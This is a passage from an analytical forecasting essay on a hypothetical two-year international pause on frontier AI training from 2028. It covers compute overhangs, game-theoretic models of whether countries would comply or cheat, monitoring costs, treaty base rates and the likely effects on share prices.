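On these assumptions, the further off a milestone is when a two-year pause begins, the less the pause delays it. For example, work that would take four years at the starting pace would take 23 months without a pause. With the pause, it would be finished nine months after the pause ends, or 33 months from the start, which is a delay of ten months.

The rule that progress speeds up with the square root of compute is itself a guess. According to Forethought, Plan A estimates that ten times the compute would make an intelligence explosion (runaway improvement of AI by AI) go about five times as fast, compared with 3.2 times under the square-root rule. On Plan A's estimate, 16 times the compute would make progress about seven times as fast instead of four, presumably in part because compute would then run the AI researchers as well as their experiments. New algorithms can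 also accumulate during the pause. A technique that helps only above 10^26 FLOP would go unused until January 2030, when every company could try it at once.

### Looking for overhangs in history

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have caught up quickly after interruptions. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched for such cases in a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies, several hundred graphs in all. It looked for steady growth, then a pause, then a rapid return to the old trend. A case counted only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had caused the rapid return. The search found no such cases, with one partial exception.

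The exception is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when the Second World War diverted industry, and it didn't properly resume until 1963, when the first jet-powered record car appeared. Engines had kept improving in the meantime, especially jet engines for aircraft. Records then rose very fast for two years but stalled again before reaching the old trend. Few people spent serious money on the record, and they might have adopted jets sooner for a more valuable technology.

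Optical cables fit the expected shape better, but their progress paused because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, not because of anything external. Progress in particle accelerators slowed and sped up for similar reasons. The author couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after American Prohibition (1920 to 1933), which otherwise looks like a proper test because brewing and distilling continued abroad and American industry improved. Alcohol consumption was lower after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

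This evidence is weaker than the several hundred graphs might suggest. Most of the technologies never had a pause imposed from outside that later ended, so they couldn't show whether such a pause leads to an overhang. A base rate has to be calculated from the number of pauses rather than technologies, and the study describes only two clear pauses, one of which lacks the necessary data.

The study's explanations are more useful than its count. AI Impacts suggests that governments seldom lift bans completely, that investors and talented people move away from a restricted field, and that makers of the main input lose customers and so improve it more slowly. These explanations apply less to the example pause than to a general ban, because the pause has a fixed end date and companies can still sell access to existing models, which gives them reason to keep buying chips.

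A commenter on the AI Impacts study raised a stronger objection. Progress in many technologies depends mainly on research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause. AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper. If that is right, the history of optical cables and racing cars is weak evidence about AI. The study is probably a reason to doubt a full return to the old trend, but not a reason to ignore the table above.

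### Making the new data centres destructible

Plan A would create a much larger overhang than the example pause, because it restrains software for a decade while compute keeps growing. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, said in an interview that countries that abandoned the deal might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Forethought calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year without the added compute would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

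The plan is to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal fails. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches that each side's rival controls. In Forethought's account, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips work only while they receive encrypted messages from the other side. A country that catches its rival cheating stops the messages and destroys the rival's data centres, which should return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

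Forethought sees three difficulties with this scheme. First, inspectors would have to detect cheating within days, perhaps faster, because a rapid explosion could be over before a slower inspection caught it. Second, the other side would have to destroy the machines before the cheating country copied its models elsewhere. Third, leaders would have to carry out the strikes, and that threat is hard to believe. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, but this scheme requires a country to strike its rival's data centres and lose its own in return. The country would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres, which by the 2030s might be most of the economy.

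Forethought leans towards the alternative of banning new data centres and chip factories while letting AI improve slowly through software (the bottom row of the overhang table). This has drawbacks, since algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable text may be easier to oversee than small, efficient ones that don't. But governments that began this way could add chips later, and it would be very hard to tear down data centres and factories once they were built.

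### Forecasting both periods together

Evidence that AI progress would barely slow under the limit is often evidence against a surge after the limit lifts, although critics of a pause sometimes predict both, and both could happen. If progress depends on very large training runs, the limit holds it back, and companies have a lot to gain when the limit lifts. If progress depends on ideas, data and small experiments, it continues during the pause, and lifting the limit changes less.

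Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that progress depends mainly on large runs. The other figures are also invented and apply to the earlier capabilities question of whether a public model completes at least half of the tasks that every public model failed in 2027.

| | Depends on large runs (60%) | Doesn't (40%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes by 31 December 2029 | 15% | 60% | 33% |
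| Yes by 31 December 2030 | 65% | 80% | 71% |

The two views are 45 points apart when the pause ends but only 15 points apart a year later. The original question covers only the later date, so its answer would be weak evidence about which view was right. Asking it about the end of 2029 as well would give stronger evidence.

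## Forecasting whether countries would comply and how long a pause would last

The chips that accumulate during a pause also affect whether the pause lasts. A country that starts cheating in the second year has more compute than it had in the first, so it can get further before anyone reacts. A forecaster therefore needs to know what each government gains from a pause, what it could gain by cheating, and how quickly its rival could find out and respond.

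### Why a government might want a pause and still cheat

Two governments that fear a catastrophe would both prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each might do better still if only its rival paused. Critics of a pause usually conclude from this that both will race.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when that conclusion fails. (Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.) In their model, a country that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. In the harshest version, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe subtracts C from each country's payoff, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing one.

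Suppose the two countries are equally capable. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This is less than 0.5 once C exceeds about 1.6, so a government that considers a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good should pause if its rival does too. If the rival is racing, pausing is the better choice only when C exceeds about 8.9. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the two governments trust each other.

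The lower threshold moves a lot when the assumptions change. The table applies the paper's formulas.

| Assumption | C needed for a stable mutual pause |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.6 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the winner's benefit | 0.8 |
| Twice as much uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | 0.8 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe | 2.9 |
| The stronger country would win 75% of the time if both paused | 2.9 |

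In the last row, only the weaker country is hard to persuade, because it gains the most from racing while its rival holds back.

Roussel and colleagues argue from open letters, polls and safety summits since 2023 that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. This is weak evidence about C, which depends on how leaders weigh a catastrophe against beating a rival. The model also favors a pause by assuming that pausing removes all the risk and that somebody still wins in the end. If AI built by a country that had paused still carried a 5% risk, the threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.7. The model also assumes that governments choose only once, with no inspectors and no chance to react.

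### The response window

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, adds inspectors and time to react. In its model, the leading country starts six months ahead. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader halts, the follower needs longer than six months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. In the simplest version of the model,

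catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research when the leader halts. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, and a six-month lag takes 12 months to close. A follower that copied nothing would need only six. The 12 months is itself an assumption, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

During a mutual pause, neither country advances and the gap between them stays the same. But compute doubles every six months in the model, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.61 months if it starts after a year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two years. If the leader can restart at once, it has that long to respond.

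### When inspections cost more than the pause is worth

Gan then gives each outcome a value.

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries comply | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret and its rival responds too late | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values are based on an assumed payoff of 1 for survival and 4 for control of the future. The countries split the payoff for control equally unless one breaks out. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10% if both comply, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both comply, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

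A government that cheats and is caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0, while one that isn't caught in time gets 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because its average payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying. At that rate 68% of attempts would still succeed, so the pause holds only because governments with nothing to gain on average don't try.

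As the response window shrinks, inspectors must discover cheating faster to keep a 32% chance of finding it within the window. The required rate is 0.383 divided by the window in months, which is 0.032 discoveries a month at the start of the pause (an average wait of 31 months) and 0.067 at month 24.

Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for each discovery per month. A country would therefore pay for a discovery rate of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 per month. At that rate, inspectors can deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months. The window falls below this length at month 18.9. After that, enough inspection to deter cheating would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

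### Applying the model to the example pause

Gan's pause lasts 36 months, but the example pause lasts 24. This makes a large difference because a scheduled end also limits how long the leader waits. At month 16.5, in mid-May 2029, the pause has about 7.5 months left, which is about how long the follower needs to catch up. A follower that starts cheating any later will still be behind when the leader restarts on schedule. The window is still longer than 6.89 months at that point, so on the baseline figures cooperation doesn't fail during the example pause.

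This depends on both governments believing that the pause will end on time. If they expect an extension, the limit of month 18.9 (late July 2029) applies again. A follower could also use the last few months to close part of the gap, but the model doesn't include the benefit of doing so.

The baseline figures are also fragile. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Last month when cooperation is supportable |
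|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in an open race | 10.8 |
| Copying supplies only 41% of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
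| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

Matched safety research helps by making compliance safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's illustration, it cuts the risk under compliance from 10% to 6.8%, so countries are less tempted to cheat and will pay for more inspections. The critical window then falls to 5.44 months.

Monitoring costs and compute growth affect the date most among the inputs Gan varies one at a time. If compute stopped growing, the window would not shrink, which is a strong argument for limiting chip production as well as training. Doubling the time AI takes to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts, from 18 to 36 months, moves the date only from 18.9 to 19.1.

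Monitoring may get cheaper. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that near-term research and government policy can reduce both its cost and the security concerns it raises. According to the summary of Rodriguez and Cox's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, adding perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Gan's 27 can't be compared with this estimate because it isn't in dollars, and it also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in. Astral Codex Ten estimated in July 2026 that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, so it might not be ready when the example pause begins.

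The values assigned to survival and control are the weakest inputs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides them. The results also depend on the assumed risks of catastrophe. When the paper replaces these with risks from its own simulation of AI development (about 2% if both countries comply for 36 months and 80% if they race), the leader at first fears a race too much to resume development, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection deters it. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less deadly, to month 10.4. In a milder version, where unrestrained development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, a pause is worth so little that cooperation fails almost immediately.

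The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it. But in the paper's simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first. If all that matters is who gets there first, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

The assumption that the gap between leader and follower stays fixed probably fits the example pause worst. The pause lets companies train models up to the limit and continue research on algorithms, so the follower could legally catch up with much of the leader's work. Between countries with equal capabilities and compute, the pause holds until month 12.4 if a country that cheats needs a 12-month lead to win, and never holds if six months is enough. The baseline result is therefore mildly encouraging, but forecasters shouldn't treat it as a prediction that the pause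 would last.

### How far a secret project could get

In the model, the follower cheats with its entire AI programme, but a real secret project would probably have far fewer chips. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. A secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion that gave its country a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo similarly says in his interview that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare.

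Under the square-root rule used earlier, a project with 1.5% of a country's chips does its own research at about 12% of the normal speed. In the simplest version of Gan's model, it would then need about 26 months, instead of 12, to catch up with a halted leader, so it would not catch up during a two-year pause. Even this estimate favors the cheat, because it assumes that a small secret project can copy the leader as quickly as a whole national industry can. This is compatible with Plan A's decade, since catching up with a halted rival is much easier than building something that overpowers it.

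Those who proposed the hardwired pause estimate in Mint that training a model significantly beyond the best current ones would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. They concede that a small model trained on a single computer may be impossible to detect.

A country could break the example pause's limit with far less, since about 4,000 chips running at the H100 speed used earlier would reach 10^26 operations in two years. The forecast probability that somebody will exceed the limit can therefore be much higher than the probability that somebody will gain a dangerous lead.

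*Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team behind Plan A's estimate had different intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain. One worry is that Plan A makes all AI research public, so a secret project would get the world's best algorithms. The example pause has a similar weakness, because it leaves research on algorithms unrestricted. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 9 to 100 over the two years, 1.5% of a country's chips could do by the end what 14% to 150% of them could do at the start. Plan A is meant to limit this problem by getting most of its progress from larger training runs, which the example pause can't do because it caps them.

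*AI breakout time* adds that existing models help researchers build the next ones, so a country can break out of a pause faster if models are more capable when the pause begins. If AI keeps improving until 2028, estimates based on today's models may overstate how much time governments would have to respond.

### How exit terms affect duration

Countries may also leave a pause openly or let it expire. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares ways of deciding when to relax a limit on training compute and finds a serious weakness in each. A fixed date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it may arrive when AI is no safer. Tying the decision to progress in safety tracks the danger better, but members may disagree about whether there has been enough progress.

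Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or terminate it. The five years would end more than three years after the model's baseline date, so such an agreement would probably need cheaper monitoring or limits on chip production. Plan A is less specific about who decides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, objects that the plan details how governments would see each other's compute but gives them no procedure for making decisions.

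The example pause's fixed end date protects the leader from a late secret advance, and a government may find it easier to accept two years than an open-ended commitment. But Finke points out that companies confident of the end date would prepare to expand as soon as it arrives, and that lobbyists would know when to press governments over renewal. Those who proposed the hardwired pause argue in Mint that countries have reason to comply because they could lose the benefits of future cooperation if they cheat today. That incentive weakens as a fixed end date approaches, because less cooperation is left to lose. An option to renew would restore some of it, but would also bring back the risk of a late breakout.

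Finke proposes letting a member leave the agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. A government that must keep to the limit during the notice period gets no head start, because its rivals can prepare to restart at the same time. The clause would therefore probably reduce secret cheating but make the pause more likely to end early. Finke would leave it out if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

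Such a clause is especially important for the example pause because a new American president takes office on 20 January 2029, a little over a year into the pause, and with four months' notice could take the United States out by 20 May. The United States has left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris climate agreement (twice), each time under a president who hadn't made the agreement.

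### The chance that the example pause lasts two years

Here, a pause lasts the full term if the United States and China both remain bound by the limit until 31 December 2029, even if somebody secretly breaks it. The relevant historical comparison is therefore how many agreements collapsed within two years of taking effect, rather than how many members ever violated one.

The earlier reference class had three agreements between states: the nuclear test moratorium, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Finke's survey adds five that limited weapons: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and START and New START, which capped American and Russian nuclear forces. The Iran nuclear deal, which according to Astral Codex Ten barely lasted two years, brings the total to nine.

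None of the nine agreements collapsed in its first two years, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 11, or 9%, chance that the next one will collapse that early. If the Iran deal counts as a collapse, the chance is 18%. The historical chance of lasting two years is therefore about 82% to 91%, which is probably too optimistic for AI because well-known treaties tend to be those that lasted, and most of them covered technologies that changed more slowly.

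Gan's model can adjust this estimate. The figures below are judgements, not measurements.

| | Chance | Chance of lasting the full term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections deter cheating until the end date is close enough to protect the pause | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| They stop deterring it before then | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| Total | 100% | | 80% |

An agreement can survive a breach, as the Biological Weapons Convention did. A failure to deter cheating should therefore affect compliance more than how long the pause lasts, which is a reason to accept a figure as high as 65%.

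The forecast needs a separate adjustment for the change of president, because few of the historical agreements had one so early. If there is a 15% chance that a new president ends a pause that would otherwise have lasted, the forecast falls from 80% to 68%.

Other reasonable estimates give quite different forecasts. A forecaster who thinks that inspections have only a 30% chance of deterring cheating for long enough, and that a new president has a 25% chance of leaving the pause, gets 54%. One who puts these chances at 90% and 5% gets 83%. A forecast of about 70% seems fair, but anything from 55% to 85% is defensible.

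The chance that the pause lasts its full term without a breach is lower than the 68% chance that it lasts at all. The earlier example put the chance of a breach within the two years at 33%. Suppose the pause has a 75% chance of lasting if there is no breach and a 54% chance if there is one, which is consistent with the 68%. The chance of a full term without a breach is then 0.67 × 0.75, or about 50%.

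## Forecasting the economic effects of a pause

Share prices would react to a pause long before anyone knew whether it would last, because a share is worth roughly what investors expect the company to earn over many years. In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, forecast that reaction. In his scenario, which is much like the example pause, an international agency enforces drastic limits on AI development for two years from the start of 2028. His median estimate is that the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, would drop 27.8% at once and still be down 17.6% a year later.

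| Group | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chip makers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Sellers of AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Everyone else | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

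The large cloud companies (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) lose a smaller percentage than the chip makers but more money, $7.5 trillion of the $20 trillion total. Companies outside AI recover almost completely within a year and account for more than half of the market's rebound. McCluskey expects investors to overreact briefly, and interest rates in 2029 to be about 7% with a pause and 11% without one.

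### Where the 27.8% comes from

In the model, a pause cuts spending on training by 90% and slows AI progress fivefold. Chips that companies no longer need for training become cheap to rent, so customers run existing models more. AI revenue stops growing for a year, falling only slightly from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028.

Most of the lost revenue comes after the pause. McCluskey assumes that training resumes in 2030 under rules that hold progress to half its unregulated speed. By 2040, AI revenue reaches $26 trillion a year with the pause and $200 trillion without it, the latter well above the world's total output today. The yearly gaps add up to $543 trillion, of which $1.8 trillion falls in the two pause years. Discounting (converting future sums to what they are worth to an investor now) reduces the total to $112 trillion, and the pause years still account for less than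 2% of it.

A crash this large therefore requires investors to have expected an extraordinary boom. McCluskey assumes that without a pause, economic growth would reach 30% a year by 2040. This is mainly a guess at what markets will believe in 2028. McCluskey also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. A forecaster who expects investors to be less optimistic in 2028 should predict a smaller fall.

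In one line of the model's output, the AI sector's implied loss is $840 trillion, more than eleven times the combined value of all the companies in the table. The losses by group add up to only $20 trillion, so some other step must reduce them to a possible size, and the post explains that step only in its source code. The decimal place in 27.8% is not evidence that the estimate is precise.

### Which assumptions matter

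McCluskey reran the model with different inputs, usually changing one at a time.

| Assumption | Values tried | Fall in the S&P 500 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% | 9.3 points |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training runs | Low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% | 9.0 points |
| Yearly growth of available compute | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% | 6.7 points |
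| Progress after the pause, relative to no regulation | 75% to 30% | 24.5% to 30.3% | 5.8 points |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% | 2.1 points |
| Easy gains still available from AI | Few to many | 27.1% to 28.4% | 1.3 points |

The top two rows matter most. If AI is one useful technology among several, investors have less growth to lose, and if most of its value comes from using existing models, companies can keep earning that value during a pause. Setting both rows to low gives a fall of 18.9%, and setting both to high gives 35.9%.

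Doubling the pause from one year to two adds only 0.3 points to the fall, because investors in the model care mainly about the decade that follows. Letting progress resume at 75% of its unregulated speed instead of 50% would reduce the fall by 3.3 points. The example pause ends automatically and imposes no rules afterwards, so progress could return to full speed. McCluskey doesn't test that case, but if the trend between 50% and 75% continued, the fall would be about 21%. Investors might well doubt that governments would stop regulating AI after the pause, which would make the fall larger than that.

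The range from 18.9% to 35.9% shows how the result varies when the inputs change and the model stays the same. It is not a confidence interval, and it can't show whether the model is missing something.

### The market on 14 September 2026

Investors had a chance to react to the prospect of something like a pause after Amodei and other AI company heads called for a slowdown on the weekend of 12 September. On Monday, Nvidia fell 3% and Intel 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*. An index of chip makers closed down 5.9%, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large stake in OpenAI, lost about 11%. But OpenAI had also just delayed selling its shares to the public, which postponed a possible windfall for SoftBank (Choe, 2026, *AI stocks drop, but the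 rest of Wall Street holds steadier*).

Shares in some of the largest chip buyers rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that morning that Alphabet had gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%, while Amazon had lost 1.6%. Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains, since the sector that contains them closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

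The S&P 500 hardly moved. The 0.6% fall reported in CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* was from early trading. The index closed down 0.48%, and more of its members rose than fell. It had recovered a week later, and the 7,764.70 close reported in The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026) was 1.4% above its level before Amodei's essay.

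AI shares fell much further in the following months, mostly for other reasons. Chip makers' shares lost 11.4% in one week of October, which CNA's *US chip stocks rise after steepest weekly selloff in months* attributes to inflation and doubts about whether spending on AI would pay off. By 4 December the S&P 500 was at 7,297.07 (La Nación, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026*, 2026), 4.7% below its level before the essay, though no government had agreed to a pause.

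### From a price move to a probability

An event study uses the change in a price around a piece of news to estimate what investors think the news is worth. Suppose a pause would cut the value of the S&P 500 by some percentage, and news makes a pause more likely without making it certain. The index should then fall by a fraction of the full effect:

price move = change in probability × effect if it happens

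Dividing the early fall of 0.6% by McCluskey's 27.8% gives a change in probability of about 2.2 percentage points. The closing figure gives 1.7 points. On this reading, the calls for a slowdown persuaded investors that a pause was about two percentage points more likely than they had thought on Friday.

The formula is a good approximation when investors think a pause is unlikely. If they already gave it a 50% chance, half the damage would be in the price, and the index would fall by only about 16% on the announcement instead of 27.8%. A modest fall on the day governments sign could therefore mean either that a pause would do little economic damage or that investors already expected it.

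A bigger problem is that one equation can't determine two unknowns. Every row below fits the same day.

| Effect of a pause on the S&P 500 | Change in probability, from the 0.6% fall | From the 0.48% fall |
|---|---|---|
| −50% | 1.2 points | 1.0 point |
| −27.8% | 2.2 points | 1.7 points |
| −10% | 6 points | 4.8 points |
| −3% | 20 points | 16 points |

To choose a row, a forecaster would need a separate measure of how much the probability changed, such as a heavily traded prediction market on exactly the same pause. The markets of 2026 are far too thinly traded and loosely worded to provide one.

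Even this table assumes that the news about AI caused the whole fall. Oil prices jumped that morning after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5%, and traders expected the central bank to raise rates within days. RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026) attributes the day's swings largely to oil. If oil and interest rates caused 0.3 points of the fall, the implied change in probability drops from 1.7 points to 0.6. A fall of this size also needs no special explanation. The S&P 500 fell 0.5% again on 2 November, and the Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI and tech stocks overshadow gains* (2026) attributes that fall to weak technology shares and doesn't mention a pause.

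Other news also moves share prices, so researchers usually subtract the move they would have expected from it and measure over a short period to limit its influence. But investors sometimes need longer than that to make up their minds. After the American midterm elections in November, the S&P 500 rose 1.6% on the first day. On the second it fell 4.4%, which AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* links partly to fears that the winning Democrats would pause the construction of data centres. The election therefore looks good for shares if measured over one day, but over two days they lost about 2.8%. Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, notes that voters had also passed most of 41 local measures to slow data centres, and that power and equipment suppliers had already fallen on the first day.

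Dividing 4.4% by 27.8% would suggest that the election made a two-year international pause 16 percentage points more likely, which is hard to believe. Investors feared limits on buildings, which would still have let companies train models in the buildings they had.

### A called-for slowdown is not the modelled pause

The September news also concerned something milder than the pause in McCluskey's model, which binds everyone for two years and leaves AI progressing at half speed for a decade. Amodei asked for slower progress, and no company announced a moratorium on training that weekend. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that until the companies announced one, they weren't actually slowing down.

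Investors may have raised the chance of several outcomes at once, in which case the price move is the sum of their effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mild slowdown would lower the index by 3% and became 10 percentage points more likely, while the modelled pause became only 0.65 points more likely. The first change would lower the index by 0.3% and the second by 0.18%, which together account for the observed 0.48% fall.

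### What the cloud companies' shares suggest

Comparing groups of companies tests the model more strictly than the index does. If the only news was a higher chance of McCluskey's pause, and the model was right about the effects, every group should imply the same change in the pause's probability.

| Shares | Move on 14 September | Effect in the model | Implied change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
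| S&P 500, at the close | −0.48% | −27.8% | Up 1.7 points |
| Chip makers, at the close | −5.9% | −56.2% | Up 10.5 points |
| Amazon, in the morning | −1.6% | −34.1% | Up 4.7 points |
| Microsoft, in the morning | +1.6% | −34.1% | Down 4.7 points |

These forecasts can't all be right, and those for the chip makers and Microsoft differ even in direction. Luria's explanation is that cloud companies spend enormous sums on data centres because they expect AI to keep improving. If progress slows, they can stop building, save that money, and keep earning from the data centres they have. Amazon did something similar with warehouses after the pandemic. McCluskey's post lists no assumption about this saving, which could be large.

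The model predicts that the S&P 500 would fall by 27.8% in a pause. It would fall by 22.6% if the cloud companies lost half as much as predicted, and by 17.4% if they lost nothing. Changing the assumption about these companies' losses could therefore change the forecast by more than changing any single input that McCluskey varied.

But the September gains don't prove that cloud companies would benefit from a pause. The analyst Dan Ives suggested that Meta and others could use the time to catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. A pause that also bound Meta would remove that advantage. A long pause would also take away growth that investors had already paid for, and the savings on data centres might not make up for it. The model probably overstates the cloud companies' losses, but one morning's prices aren't enough to estimate by how much.

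### How accurate such forecasts have been

The economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 regulations, most of them American environmental and workplace rules, in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000). The predicted total cost was too high for 14 regulations and too low for three. For the rest, it was about right or the evidence was unclear.

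Regulators overestimated total costs largely because their rules had less effect than expected, partly because some companies didn't comply. For the main environmental and workplace agencies, estimates of the cost per unit, such as each ton of pollution removed, were too low about as often as they were too high. Harrington and colleagues infer that regulators may have overestimated the benefits as well. Similarly, a forecaster who lowers the predicted cost of an AI pause because some development will continue despite it should also lower the predicted safety gain. However, where regulators set a price or a tradable limit and let companies choose how to meet it, even the unit cost estimates were consistently too high, because companies invented cheaper methods. A cap on AI training leaves similar room for invention in algorithms and data.

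Forecasters made a more dramatic mistake about Russia. In April 2022, two months after the invasion of Ukraine brought heavy sanctions, the International Monetary Fund predicted that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year, and the World Bank predicted 11.2%. It shrank by a little over 1%, on revised official figures. The Fund expected a further fall of 2.3% in 2023, and the economy grew by about 4%. Energy prices were high, Russia found other buyers for its oil, the central bank acted quickly to prevent a financial panic, and the government spent heavily on the war. (Some of that growth was weapons, which count towards output without making households better off.)

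The Russian forecasts and the compliance costs measured by Harrington and colleagues don't establish that McCluskey's figure is several times too high, because neither concerns share prices. The Russian forecasts were about output, which barely fell in 2022, while Moscow's main share index lost more than 40%. Both records suggest that people underestimate how well businesses adapt, which is a strong reason to shrink a forecast of lost output but a weaker reason to shrink a forecast of falling share prices. Russia is also a single case that people remember because the forecasts failed.

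### Correcting the forecast

A forecaster could adapt McCluskey's number to the example pause in three steps. The sizes of the adjustments are judgements.

1. **Rules after the pause.** The example pause has none, but investors would doubt that, so she uses the model's weakest rules. The predicted fall becomes 24.5%.
2. **Cloud companies.** She halves their losses because of the money they would save on data centres. The fall becomes 20%.
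3. **Past forecasts.** She takes off another 15% of the total for adaptation that the model misses. The fall becomes 17%.

She should also widen the range. An 80% interval from roughly zero to 34% seems reasonable, since investors might have lost faith in AI before 2028 or become far more excited about it. A forecast of lost output needs a larger correction than the one in the third step, perhaps cutting the estimate in half.

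The economic question set earlier was whether the Nasdaq-100 would close at least 30% below its June 2027 average by the end of 2028. That index has a larger share of technology stocks than the S&P 500. On several of the days described above, the broader Nasdaq composite moved between 1.2 and 1.6 times as much as the S&P 500, so a 17% fall in the S&P 500 would imply a fall of about 24% in the Nasdaq-100. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve of matching width (a standard deviation of 18 points), the chance of a fall of 30% or more is about 37%.

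The forecast also needs an estimate of how likely a 30% fall is without a pause. In September, the research firm Capital Economics expected an AI bubble to burst in 2027 and the S&P 500 to lose more than 20% by the end of that year, according to CBS News. A bust before June 2027 would lower the baseline and leave less value for a pause to destroy, while a later one could cause a 30% fall on its own. A forecaster might put the chance without a pause at 15%.

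Her answer for a world with a pause should be higher than 37%, perhaps 45%, because the accidents or job losses that led governments to pause would also frighten investors. Her two answers would then differ by 30 points, but she would attribute only 22 of those points to the pause itself.

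## Forecasting the effect of a pause on the risk of catastrophe

Supporters of a pause would accept a fall in share prices if the extra time made an AI catastrophe less likely. How much a pause would reduce the risk depends on how dangerous AI development would be without one, and on how much safer researchers could make it in the time gained. Nobody has measured either, so every published figure rests on judgement.

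### Risk per month

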